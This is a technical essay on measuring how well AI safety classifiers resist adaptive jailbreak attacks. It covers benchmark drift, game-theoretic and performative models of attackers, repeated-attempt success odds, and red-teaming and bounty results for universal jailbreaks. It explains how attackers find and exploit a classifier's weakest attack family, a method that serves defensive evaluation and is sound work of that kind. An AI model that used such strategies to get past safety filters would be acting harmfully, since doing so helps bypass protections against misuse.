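| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 10.2% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 35.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 4.1% |
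| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 2.7% |

Every model did worse on the new prompts, and the ranking changed. Qwen3Guard fell from first place to fifth, while LlamaGuard-3-1B rose from sixth to first. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.10, although with nine models the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.6 to 0.7.

Young suggests that some models may have trained on the public prompts, but says he can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that a larger share of the new prompts count as harmful (135 of 145, compared with about 800 of the 1,300 public ones). A model that rarely flags anything will look worse on the new set even if it handles each kind of prompt equally well in both.

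The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's fall. The model was right on 49 of the new prompts, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. Subtracting these from its overall results shows that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. The smallest gap in the table, 6.5 points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, could be entirely due to the mix. On harmful prompts alone, that model did somewhere between five points worse and four points better on the new set.

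These calculations depend on the number of prompts of each kind, but the rows in Young's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts, while the stated total is 1,445. The extra 100 are harmless prompts. The models' overall accuracies match the smaller total, so the mistake is probably in the description of the data rather than in the results.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts affects the ranking. Because 93% of the test set is harmful, false positives barely lower a model's score, and a model that flagged every prompt would have come first with 93%. The two models that did best on the new prompts also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones, about four times as many as Qwen3Guard. Comparing the models at equal false-positive rates would show whether the ranking really changed.

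Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's examples of new attacks include a bereaved customer asking for a late refund, and his borderline cases include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. A guard model trained to detect dangerous content could reasonably allow both. For such prompts, the fall in accuracy partly reflects a different definition of harm.

The new set is also small. Its margin of error would be about eight points if the 145 prompts were independent, but they are not, because 75 of them use just two framings. Young also acknowledges that the set may favour attack styles he expected to work.

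He recommends making generalisation the main criterion for choosing a guard model, and suggests that the models with the smallest gaps may be better where new attacks are likely. But a classifier that flags messages at random also has no gap on harmful prompts. A better criterion is the miss rate on new attacks at a false-positive rate the developer can accept. The contamination theory needs a different test, using new prompts that match the public ones in style, subject and definition of harm, so that they differ only in being new.

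## When the attacker responds to the classifier that was chosen

With adversarial shift, future attacks depend on which of the 50 candidates the developer deploys, while the test prompts are the same for all of them. This leads to a more serious objection to held-out testing than ordinary drift does:

1. Held-out error estimates a classifier's error on messages from one fixed distribution.
2. Attackers choose their messages after the developer has deployed a classifier.
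3. The distribution of attacks therefore depends on which classifier the developer chose.
4. So no sample drawn before the choice can represent the attacks that follow it.

### How much of the argument holds

Held-out error is defined for a fixed distribution. Nested cross-validation, a locked test set and the Ladder all assume that the distribution stays fixed, so none of them can measure how well a classifier will perform once attackers respond to it.

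Only some people choose their messages in response to the classifier. Harmless users have little reason to, so a false-positive rate measured on recent traffic remains a fair estimate. Many people with a harmful request probably ask once, in plain words, and give up, so their messages would be much the same whichever classifier was chosen.

The choice of classifier affects the attacks only if attackers also notice some difference between the candidates. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that users normally see a model's outputs, not its parameters. Attackers would therefore respond in the same way to two classifiers that gave the same verdict on every message. Fifty copies of one probe may give nearly identical verdicts, although D'Amour and colleagues found that copies that agree on old data can disagree on new data. If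 the copies do share their weak points, validation error can still rank them correctly, even if it is far lower than their error after attackers respond.

An old sample of attacks can represent future ones if the developer also has an accurate model of how attackers respond to a classifier. The developer could then take each old attack, work out how the attacker would alter it to get past a candidate classifier, and test the candidate on the altered version. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) uses the term strategic risk for a classifier's expected error after people have responded to it. Developers rarely have such a model of attackers, and without one the old sample cannot represent future attacks.

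### How the ranking reverses

Suppose the 400 harmful validation exchanges come from 80 attack families, with five exchanges each. Classifier A misses four of the five exchanges (80%) in one family and nothing else, so it misses 1% overall. Classifier B misses 4% of every family, or about 16 exchanges in total. Both flag the same share of harmless messages, so the developer deploys A for its lower miss rate. Attackers then try different methods until they find the family that A usually misses, and they switch to it. A now misses 80% of attacks, whereas B would have missed 4%.

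Both validation errors could be exactly right, and more exchanges from the same source would only make the developer more confident in A. But the validation error is an average that weights each attack family by its share of the sample, so an almost complete failure on 1.25% of the attacks raises A's error by just one percentage point.

The ranking reverses once more than about 3.8% of attackers switch to the weak family, if the rest keep to the old mix. At that point the weak family makes up 5% of attacks. A misses 80% of those, so its overall miss rate reaches B's 4%.

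As Fomin recounts, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks in 2025 to get past twelve recently published defences that had been reported as robust. Their results show how far static tests overstate robustness, but not how often a developer would have done better to choose a different candidate.

### Filtering as a game

Spam researchers faced this problem two decades ago. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled filtering as a game in which a spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change to it. The spammer looks for the set of changes that gets the message past the filter with the smallest loss. If even that loss is greater than the gain, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

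Dalvi and colleagues then worked out the filter's best response. For each incoming message, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into it. An innocent-looking message can therefore count as probable spam if it is a likely disguise. The table shows how many of 481 spam messages got through when the spammer could change up to 20 words and the penalty for false positives was the lowest of the three tested.

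| Spammer's changes | Missed by the standard filter | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The aware filter had a large advantage because it was built with full knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer kept attacking the standard filter. The aware filter's 93 misses are therefore close to a best case.

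The aware filter's model assumes that spammers always disguise a message when doing so is worthwhile, so the filter treats an undisguised message that the standard filter would have caught as probably legitimate. This helped it avoid false positives, but it would also let through spam that the sender hadn't bothered to disguise. A safety classifier designed only for adaptive attackers could likewise fail on the simplest harmful requests.

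When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game with added words never stabilized. The spammer added words that the current filter associated with legitimate mail. Those words became common in spam, so the next filter no longer associated them with legitimate mail, and the spammer dropped them. The filter after that made the association again. Filter performance alternated between two levels for as long as the simulation ran.

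The order of moves also matters. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modeled the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer commits to a classifier and the sender then responds to it. They argued that the usual worst-case assumption, an opponent who wants to cause the developer as much loss as possible, is often too pessimistic. A fraudster, for example, wants the filter to make mistakes only because they help him get money.

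To test this, Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on old emails and tested them on later ones from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter significantly outperformed ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and did significantly worse in five. Against the worst-case version of their own method, it did significantly better in 48 and significantly worse in nine. The gain was slight on a collection that covered only about three months, probably because the emails had hardly changed.

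These results are encouraging but indirect, because the people who sent the test emails had never encountered these filters. The experiment shows that modeling an opponent can help filters handle spam that changes over several years, but it doesn't measure how well they would do against someone probing them.

### What a response costs the developer

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version of the game, in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier and a player called Contestant may then alter an input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant alters an input only if the change costs less than 2 and turns a rejection into an acceptance. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly. This goal fits disguised requests because a disguised request is as harmful as the plain one.

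Jury's best response is often a lower threshold. In the earlier threshold example, a disguise that lowered attackers' scores by one standard deviation raised the miss rate from 18% to 54%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount, from 3.09 to 2.09, brings the miss rate back to 18%, but the classifier then flags 1.8% of harmless messages instead of 0.1%. A developer who can flag at most 0.1% of harmless messages can't use that threshold and needs a classifier whose scores are harder to lower.

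For some kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a classifier that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible result against Contestant. They also proved that for costs in general, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

All of this requires each side to know a great deal about the other. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that in Brückner and Scheffer's game, the attacker knows the classifier fully and the developer knows the attacker's costs and options perfectly. Neither assumption is realistic for a chatbot. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies attackers who have to estimate an unpublished classifier from examples. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a developer who doesn't know what people want or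 what changes cost them. That developer can't calculate the best classifier in advance and has to learn from repeated rounds of deployment.

### Stable and optimal classifiers

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the response without modelling anyone's costs. They write θ for a classifier's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of messages that follows its deployment. If ℓ(z; θ) is the classifier's loss on message z, its performative risk is

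PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The same θ appears twice, because changing the classifier changes both the verdicts and the messages. Ordinary validation changes only the verdicts.

A classifier is performatively optimal if no other classifier has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, once it is deployed, no other classifier would have a lower loss on the messages that follow. A developer who has deployed a stable classifier has no reason to retrain. In strategic classification, the performatively optimal classifier is also the best first move in the Stackelberg game.

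Classifiers A and B show the difference, with the miss rate as the loss. After B is deployed, no family is more promising to attackers than another, so we assume that they return to the old mix.

| Deployed classifier | A's miss rate on the attacks that follow | B's miss rate on the attacks that follow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4% |
| B | 1% | 4% |

The performative risks are 80% for A and 4% for B, so B is optimal. Neither is stable, because the attacks made while either classifier is in use make the other look better. A developer who each month chose whichever classifier had the lower error on last month's attacks would alternate between them indefinitely, with a miss rate of 80% every other month.

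If attackers remembered the weak family and kept using it after the switch, B would be stable as well. Perdomo and colleagues rule out such memory by assuming that the same classifier always leads to the same distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a version of the theory in which the next distribution also depends on the current one.

A stable choice can also be a bad one. Suppose there are two other classifiers, C and D. When C is deployed, it misses 50% of attacks and D would miss 60%. When D is deployed, it misses 10% and C would miss 5%. The developer would do best to keep D, but C looks better on the traffic that follows D's deployment. If the developer switches to C, it also looks better on the new traffic, so the developer sees no reason to switch back. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal and study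 ways to minimise performative risk directly.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that if a developer retrains on the messages that follow each deployment, the classifiers converge on a single stable one provided that

ε < γ/β.

The three quantities have the following meanings:

- ε limits how strongly messages respond. When the parameters change by one unit of distance, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance that messages would have to travel to turn the old distribution into the new one.
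- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. It has to be positive, a condition known as strong convexity.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the messages change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, less than 0.1% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining may never converge, and Perdomo and colleagues show that the same can happen when the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness. Under somewhat different conditions on the loss, they also show that every stable classifier is close to every optimal one when ε is small.

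Attackers can easily violate the condition on ε. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference between performative prediction and the game models is that performative prediction assumes people respond smoothly, while the game models derive responses from people's goals. But an attacker looking for the weakest point may not respond smoothly. Suppose a classifier misses 4.1% of one attack family and 4.0% of another, and a slight adjustment swaps the two figures. Attackers who know this would all switch families. However small the adjustment, the distribution changes by the same large amount, so no finite ε is big enough. Real attackers couldn't detect such a small difference, so their shift would be more gradual, but they would notice the difference between 4% and 80%.

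The theorem's conditions on the loss also limit where it applies. A logistic probe with a penalty on squared weights satisfies the curvature condition. A heavier penalty increases γ, which makes retraining more likely to converge but also makes the probe less flexible. A fine-tuned language model's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The developer also lacks access to D(θ) itself and has only a sample of messages. In the theorem's finite-sample version, the number of messages needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes it impossibly large for a probe that takes thousands of activations as inputs. The sample would also need correct labels, but the attacks most useful for retraining are the ones the classifier missed.

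Empirical evidence is scarce as well. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that recorded how a real population responded to a series of deployed models. Researchers have instead used synthetic data, or real data with an artificial response added. The theory can explain why retraining might cycle, but it gives no value of ε for attacks on chatbots.

### Many attempts at a small chance

An attacker can exploit a classifier's mistakes without understanding the classifier. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a simple model in which rejected loan applicants try again with feature values copied at random from other applicants. If attackers facing classifier A similarly replaced each blocked message once with a random one from the old mix, the share who got through would rise from 1% to 1.99%.

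More generally, if each of N independent attempts has a probability p of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A classifier that stops 99.9% of attempts (p = 0.001) has about a 95% chance of missing at least one of N = 3,000 attempts. Halving p to 0.0005 reduces that chance only to 78%. The validation set in the running example is too small to measure such rates, since the expected number of misses in 400 exchanges is 0.4 at p = 0.001.

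Attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same message again usually gets the same verdict, and small variations on one idea tend to fail together, so 3,000 messages may amount to only a few dozen independent attempts. Attackers also differ in ability. If one in ten has a 0.01 chance of success per attempt and the others have none, the average chance is still 0.001, but only about 10% of the attackers will have succeeded after 3,000 attempts each.

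Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who starts at 0.001 but improves to 0.01 after 100 attempts has about a 96% chance of success by attempt 400. The formula is therefore best read as a reference point. It overstates the danger from people who repeat themselves and understates it from those who learn. (Getting past the classifier isn't always enough, either, because the main model may still refuse or give a useless answer.)

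### What holds attackers back

Few attackers can make 3,000 attempts. If someone has five accounts and the developer closes each after ten flagged messages, N is about 50 and the chance of success at p = 0.001 falls to 5%. Such bans are a strong defence against unskilled searching, but much weaker against someone who can practise elsewhere, for example on an open model with similar weaknesses.

Disguising a message can also make it less useful to the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product. Similarly, a heavily disguised request may produce an answer that is no use to the attacker. This protects best against people with little at stake, because someone who badly wants a particular answer will put up with a lot of inconvenience.

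Frequent updates make what attackers have learned out of date as long as the new classifier has different weak points, which it may not if it is trained on nearly the same data. Updates can also reopen old gaps, as in the alternating spam filters, so developers have good reason to keep earlier attacks in the training set. Keeping the classifier secret helps for a while, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider it a robust solution, because details may leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions.

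The strongest reply is that many people never adapt. If only 1% of attackers moved to A's weak family, A would miss about 1.8% of attacks, which is still better than B's 4%. Average held-out error is the right measure for people who ask once and plainly, if the held-out sample resembles what they send.

But this reply counts every attack equally. Suppose the 1% who adapt would each cause ten times as much harm as the others. A would then let through about twice as much harm as B. Methods also spread. A skilled attacker may need weeks to find the weak family, but once a description is public, people with no skill can copy the attack. The share of attackers who adapt is therefore a poor guide to the share who will eventually use an adapted attack.

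### Average, worst family or effort

Choosing by average miss rate makes the best use of a small data set, because every exchange contributes to one figure. It is the natural criterion for ordinary misuse, but it has the weakness that led the developer to choose A.

The developer could instead choose the candidate with the lowest miss rate on its worst attack family. That rate is 80% for A and 4% for B. Group DRO, which Fomin mentions, applies the same idea during training by minimising the loss on the worst of several predefined groups. Choosing by the worst family accounts for attackers who switch to the family that the classifier misses most often, but it covers only families that the developer already knows about.

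The worst miss rate across families is also very sensitive to chance. With five exchanges per family, a single miss counts as 20%. If B's true miss rate is 4% in every family, there is about a 70% chance that it misses at least two of five in at least one of the 80 families, for an apparent worst rate of 40% or more. Taking the maximum over many small families makes every candidate look too bad, unlike selection by average error, which makes the winner look too good. Using larger families reduces the problem, as does comparing the candidates on the same exchanges, though five exchanges per family can reveal only large differences.

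Treating all families alike also ignores that some attacks are much harder to carry out than others. An effort-based criterion accounts for this by estimating the work an attacker needs for one success. If an attempt in a given family takes t hours and succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the expected time to one success is t/p hours. The attacker picks the family with the shortest expected time, so the developer picks the classifier that makes this time longest.

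For A and B, the answer depends on how hard the weak family is to use. In the table, an attempt in any other family takes six minutes, and A actually misses nothing outside its weak family.

| Criterion | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 1% | 4% | A |
| Miss rate on the worst family | 80% | 4% | B |
| Time to one success, if an attempt in the weak family takes 6 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 2.5 hours | B |
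| Time to one success, if an attempt in the weak family takes 10 hours | 12.5 hours | 2.5 hours | A |

The two classifiers are equally good when an attempt in the weak family takes two hours. If it takes longer, B's small but widespread weakness is easier to exploit, and the worst-family criterion leads to the wrong choice.

Effort comes closest to what the developer wants to know, but it is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. It depends on who is attacking, what they learn from failures and whether they can reuse someone else's work. If the first attacker publishes a template, the ten hours may shrink to six minutes for later attackers. A validation set written before the classifier existed contains no information about any of this. The developer can use average and worst-family miss rates to narrow 50 candidates to a few, but comparing those by effort requires people to attack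 each one directly.

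## What live red-teaming measures, and how precisely

Once the developer has narrowed the 50 candidates to a few, people can attack each one. In live red-teaming, attackers see the finished classifier's decisions and adjust their next attempt, which they can't do in a static test. The result is still an estimate, with its own bias and variance. A different group of attackers, or the same group with another week, would produce a different figure.

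Red-teaming results are biased when the test differs from real attacks. Hired red-teamers may be less skilled or persistent than the most dangerous attackers, which makes a classifier look harder to break than it is. They may also get better feedback than a real attacker would, which has the opposite effect. The results also have high variance because successful attacks are rare. A validation set may contain 20 misses, while months of red-teaming may turn up one serious weakness.

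### Three measures of effort

Success within a budget is the share of attackers who get past the classifier in a fixed number of hours or queries. Time to first success is how long an attacker takes to get past it for the first time. Vulnerabilities per thousand queries is the number of distinct weaknesses found for every thousand messages sent.

If successes occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, each of the first two measures can be calculated from the other. The average time to a success is 1/λ, and the share of attackers who succeed within b hours is 1 − e^(−λb). At one success per 100 hours, 18% of attackers succeed within 20 hours. If attackers learn as they go, the rate rises, and the result for one time limit no longer determines the result for another.

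Time to first success is easy to miscalculate because some attackers give up or run out of time. Suppose the true average for this classifier is 100 hours, and ten people each attack it for up to 20 hours. On average, 1.8 of them succeed, taking 9.7 hours each. Reporting 9.7 hours would understate the true average by a factor of ten because it leaves out everyone who failed. Dividing the total hours spent by all ten people by the number of successes gives about the right answer.

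### A difference that held-out data did not show

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested the same classifiers on held-out data and against live attacks. Their classifier, small by current standards, read the next sentence of a story and flagged it if a character got hurt. They trained a first version on ordinary story excerpts. Contractors then attacked it, and the researchers retrained it on the attacks and on machine-written paraphrases of them. They kept the total number of training examples the same throughout.

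On 100,033 new excerpts from the ordinary source, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries and flagged about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. But contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the original. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% intervals, for contractors who worked unaided and for those who had software to help them revise their text.

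| Contractors | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With software | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The held-out test could hardly have shown an improvement of this size, even on ordinary excerpts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 0.08% to 0.04%, the researchers would have needed about 56,000 excerpts containing injuries, which they could find only by labeling about 2.3 million excerpts. Live attacks gave narrower intervals relative to the estimates because contractors produced many more successes, one every 13 to 44 minutes on average.

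The times also depend on the attackers. Attackers took 20 or 13 minutes to fool the original classifier, depending on the software. The ratio between the two classifiers' times was about the same either way (2.2 and 2.0), which suggests that comparisons carry over to other attackers better than absolute times do.

Even the ratio doesn't measure how severe the successful attacks were. Contractors' attacks on the final classifier tended to be borderline cases, such as text that only implied an injury. Members of the research team also attacked the classifiers and found more blatant failures, partly because they searched differently. A developer who relied only on the contractors would have underestimated how serious the remaining weaknesses were.

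### An average of 4.4% and one complete break

Anthropic tested its first generation of constitutional classifiers in both ways in early 2025. In the static test, it sent 10,000 machine-written attacks to a version of Claude. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The attacks were not independent, because the test set combined a limited stock of techniques and applied them to ten questions. The sampling error on the 4.4% is therefore larger than the roughly 0.4 percentage points it would be for independent attacks.

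Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded version of the same model for a week. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to all the questions in a set, in this case eight. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and one of the four did so with a strategy that Anthropic judged universal. (The same number, 339, passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who never got that far.)

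The 4.4% and the public trial's result can both be right, although the first might suggest that the system was nearly secure and the second that it was broken. The 4.4% is an average over fixed prompts, and nobody changed a prompt after it failed. In the trial, attackers were searching for a strategy that worked, and they needed only one. If a developer blocks half of the successful prompts, the average halves, but an attacker who finds the other half is no worse off.

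The average can't predict, even roughly, how the search would turn out. If success on each question were independent, with a 4.4% chance, a strategy would work on all eight with a probability of 0.044⁸, or about one in 70 billion, and 300,000 chats would almost certainly have produced no such strategy. If a strategy that worked on one question always worked on the rest, someone would have succeeded after about 23 attempts. The actual probability was somewhere between these extremes, and the static test could not show where.

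No participant answered all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day trial would have reported zero successes. All four successes came in the last two days. If successes had arrived at a constant rate, all four would fall in the last two days less than 1% of the time. Participants were therefore probably learning, although the prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have increased effort.

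In an earlier bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues had 183 active participants attack the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, and none found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. The 90% interval for that estimate is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, because the researchers inferred working time from usage logs and calibrated it with participants' own reports, which may be too high. Even if 4,720 hours were exact, finding nothing would still be compatible with a true rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. The difference between none in 4,720 hours and one in 3,700 is therefore no evidence that the prototype was stronger.

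### Bias from the grader and the rules

In the bounty programme, an automated grader checked whether an answer contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited this grader, with answers that scored well but were much less useful than their scores implied. Such reports make a classifier look weaker than it is. Another report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error that released some text after the classifier had flagged it. The error was a real weakness in the system, but a different classifier would not have fixed it.

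Anthropic points out that the public trial favoured the attackers in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and close gaps as they appeared. Other conditions favoured the defence. The trial lasted only a week, and a $20,000 prize may not attract the most skilled attackers. Overall, the trial could have overstated or understated how well the classifiers resist attack.

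### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems: an older pair of classifiers that check prompts and replies separately, a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, a two-stage version of that classifier, and the production system with a probe. They measured the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight target questions, with each answer earning at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model.

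With so few successes, the uncertainty is easiest to calculate from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the true average count at which a result at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the average at which a result at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. For a single vulnerability, the ends are 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing them by 198, the number of queries in thousands, gives the last row of the table.

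| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. The oldest system had 13 vulnerabilities and the production system had one, but the production system received only 22% of their combined queries. If the two were equally robust, the production system would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Its measured rate of vulnerabilities per query is about a quarter of the oldest system's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from less than 0.01 to 1.8.

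The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is somewhat better. The three newer systems, which do this, had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the one that doesn't. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is suggestive, but the systems were grouped this way here after the counts were known. Cunningham and colleagues did have good reason to expect the improvement, since they designed the exchange classifier to close known gaps.

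The counts alone are not enough to rank the three newer systems. The researchers would need roughly 900,000 queries against each system to have an 80% chance of confirming even a fourfold difference like the one between the oldest and newest systems. They would need about 4.6 million against each to have the same chance of confirming a twofold difference, from 0.010 to 0.005 per thousand.

### Why the true uncertainty is larger

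The Poisson calculation treats vulnerabilities as independent, but one skilled person can turn a single insight into several reports. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system came from five separate discoveries, the interval for its rate would widen from 0.010–0.032 to about 0.006–0.044. The number of people who succeeded indicates precision better than the number of successes, as with test exchanges written by a few authors.

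A query is also a poor unit of effort. Red-teamers sent the production system about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so some presumably used automated tools. If an attacker's script sends ten times as many useless messages, the measured vulnerability rate falls even though the classifier is no stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were not really red-teaming. The denominator therefore depends on the classifier under test. A stricter classifier pushes more users over the 5% line, which adds their queries to the total and lowers the rate.

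The rules also changed between campaigns. From the two-stage system onwards, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old questions and grading rubrics for practice, and stopped charging queries against a credit allowance. They also raised the top reward and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice material should help attackers find more successful attacks. Lower rewards for partial success may mean fewer reports of attacks that work on only six or seven questions, and removing the credit charge probably means more queries per discovery. It is unknown which of these effects was larger.

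The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the first change matters little, because earlier results suggest that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. That is plausible, but a more capable model may be better at following an attacker's complicated instructions, and a probe's input is the guarded model's activations, which change with the model.

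Discovery times don't settle the ranking either. The production system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of the four systems, but a minimum tends to fall as more vulnerabilities are found. If discovery times were exponentially distributed with the same average for every system, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take a thirteenth as long, on average, as a single discovery. The 30 hours also include only the time of the person who succeeded. Counting everyone's time, red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the production system per high-risk vulnerability, with a 95% interval from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

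Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. More queries from the same participants would have narrowed the interval around the programme's result, but wouldn't have made up for the absence of those experts.

### What government testers report

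The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, usually reports effort as expert working time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have examined. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers to requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The testers used a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

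The fortyfold increase rests on one time for each system. If times to success are exponentially distributed, two single observations with a ratio of 42 give a 95% interval for the true ratio from about 1.1 to 1,600. Experts' times may vary less than an exponential distribution implies, and the need for a new attack is also evidence of improvement, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

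Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls the measure "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. On one model, his team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A single time for a whole system would hide this difference, so testers have to state which requests they tried as well as who tried them.

Results from 2026 are in the same range. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published about six weeks later, describes several rounds of testing by the institute, with OpenAI improving its safeguards in response. The testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours.

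These testers had more help than a real attacker would. OpenAI let them read the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' labels in real time. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need at least as many hours as they did. But this access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, and the institute expects further red-teaming to find similar ones.

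### Replaying attacks on other candidates

Live attacks are expensive, so a developer may collect them against one candidate classifier and replay them on the others. This comparison is biased against the candidate that the attackers targeted, as with the offensive messages that Dinan and colleagues collected. When Ziegler and colleagues replayed their contractors' attacks, the targeted classifier missed all of them by construction.

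Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty programme on an improved system. Fewer succeeded than on the prototype, even though the new system refused far less harmless traffic. They caution that the result may not be fully representative, because the red-teamers had never tried to get past the improved system.

The same problem affects tests after a repair. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards, and on 0% after OpenAI added further protections. This result shows that the repair worked against that attack, but not how well the best attack from a new search of the same length would do.

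Replays are more informative when attackers have targeted every candidate. Suppose that 25% of the attacks that fool candidate A also fool B, while 75% of those that fool B also fool A. Both percentages count the same shared attacks, so three times as many attacks fool A as fool B. A developer who replayed only the attacks found against A would see miss rates of 100% for A and 25% for B. Replaying only those found against B would give 75% for A and 100% for B.

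This calculation assumes attackers searched the same pool of ideas for both candidates. It is invalid if they tailored their attacks closely to each one. Ziegler and colleagues found a lopsided pattern of this kind. Attacks on their final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, but most attacks on the earlier ones failed against the final classifier. They concluded that the final classifier's remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that retraining had not removed, rather than new ones that retraining had introduced.

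### A fair comparison

To choose between finalists, the developer needs to vary only the classifier. The questions, rewards, grader and guarded model should be the same, and each threshold should give the same false-positive rate on recent traffic. Each finalist should also get the same budget, fixed in advance. Ziegler and colleagues equalised time rather than the number of attacks collected, because different contractors did well against different classifiers and a fixed number of attacks could have biased the comparison.

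The same people should attack every finalist, in random order and without knowing which is which. Differences in skill then cancel out, because the developer compares each person's results across candidates. Random order matters because attackers learn. If everyone attacked A before B, practice on A would make B look weaker. Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier each day and did not reveal which one it was.

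Even with this design, the comparison takes a lot of work. Suppose each person attacks two finalists until they succeed, and the times are exponentially distributed, with averages that depend on the person and the classifier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference, the developer needs about 54 attackers. If a success takes 30 hours on average against one finalist and 60 against the other, the attackers will spend about 4,900 hours in total, slightly more than the estimate for Anthropic's entire bounty programme on the prototype. Detecting a fourfold difference takes only about 14 attackers. Developers can therefore compare two or three finalists this way, but not 50 candidates.

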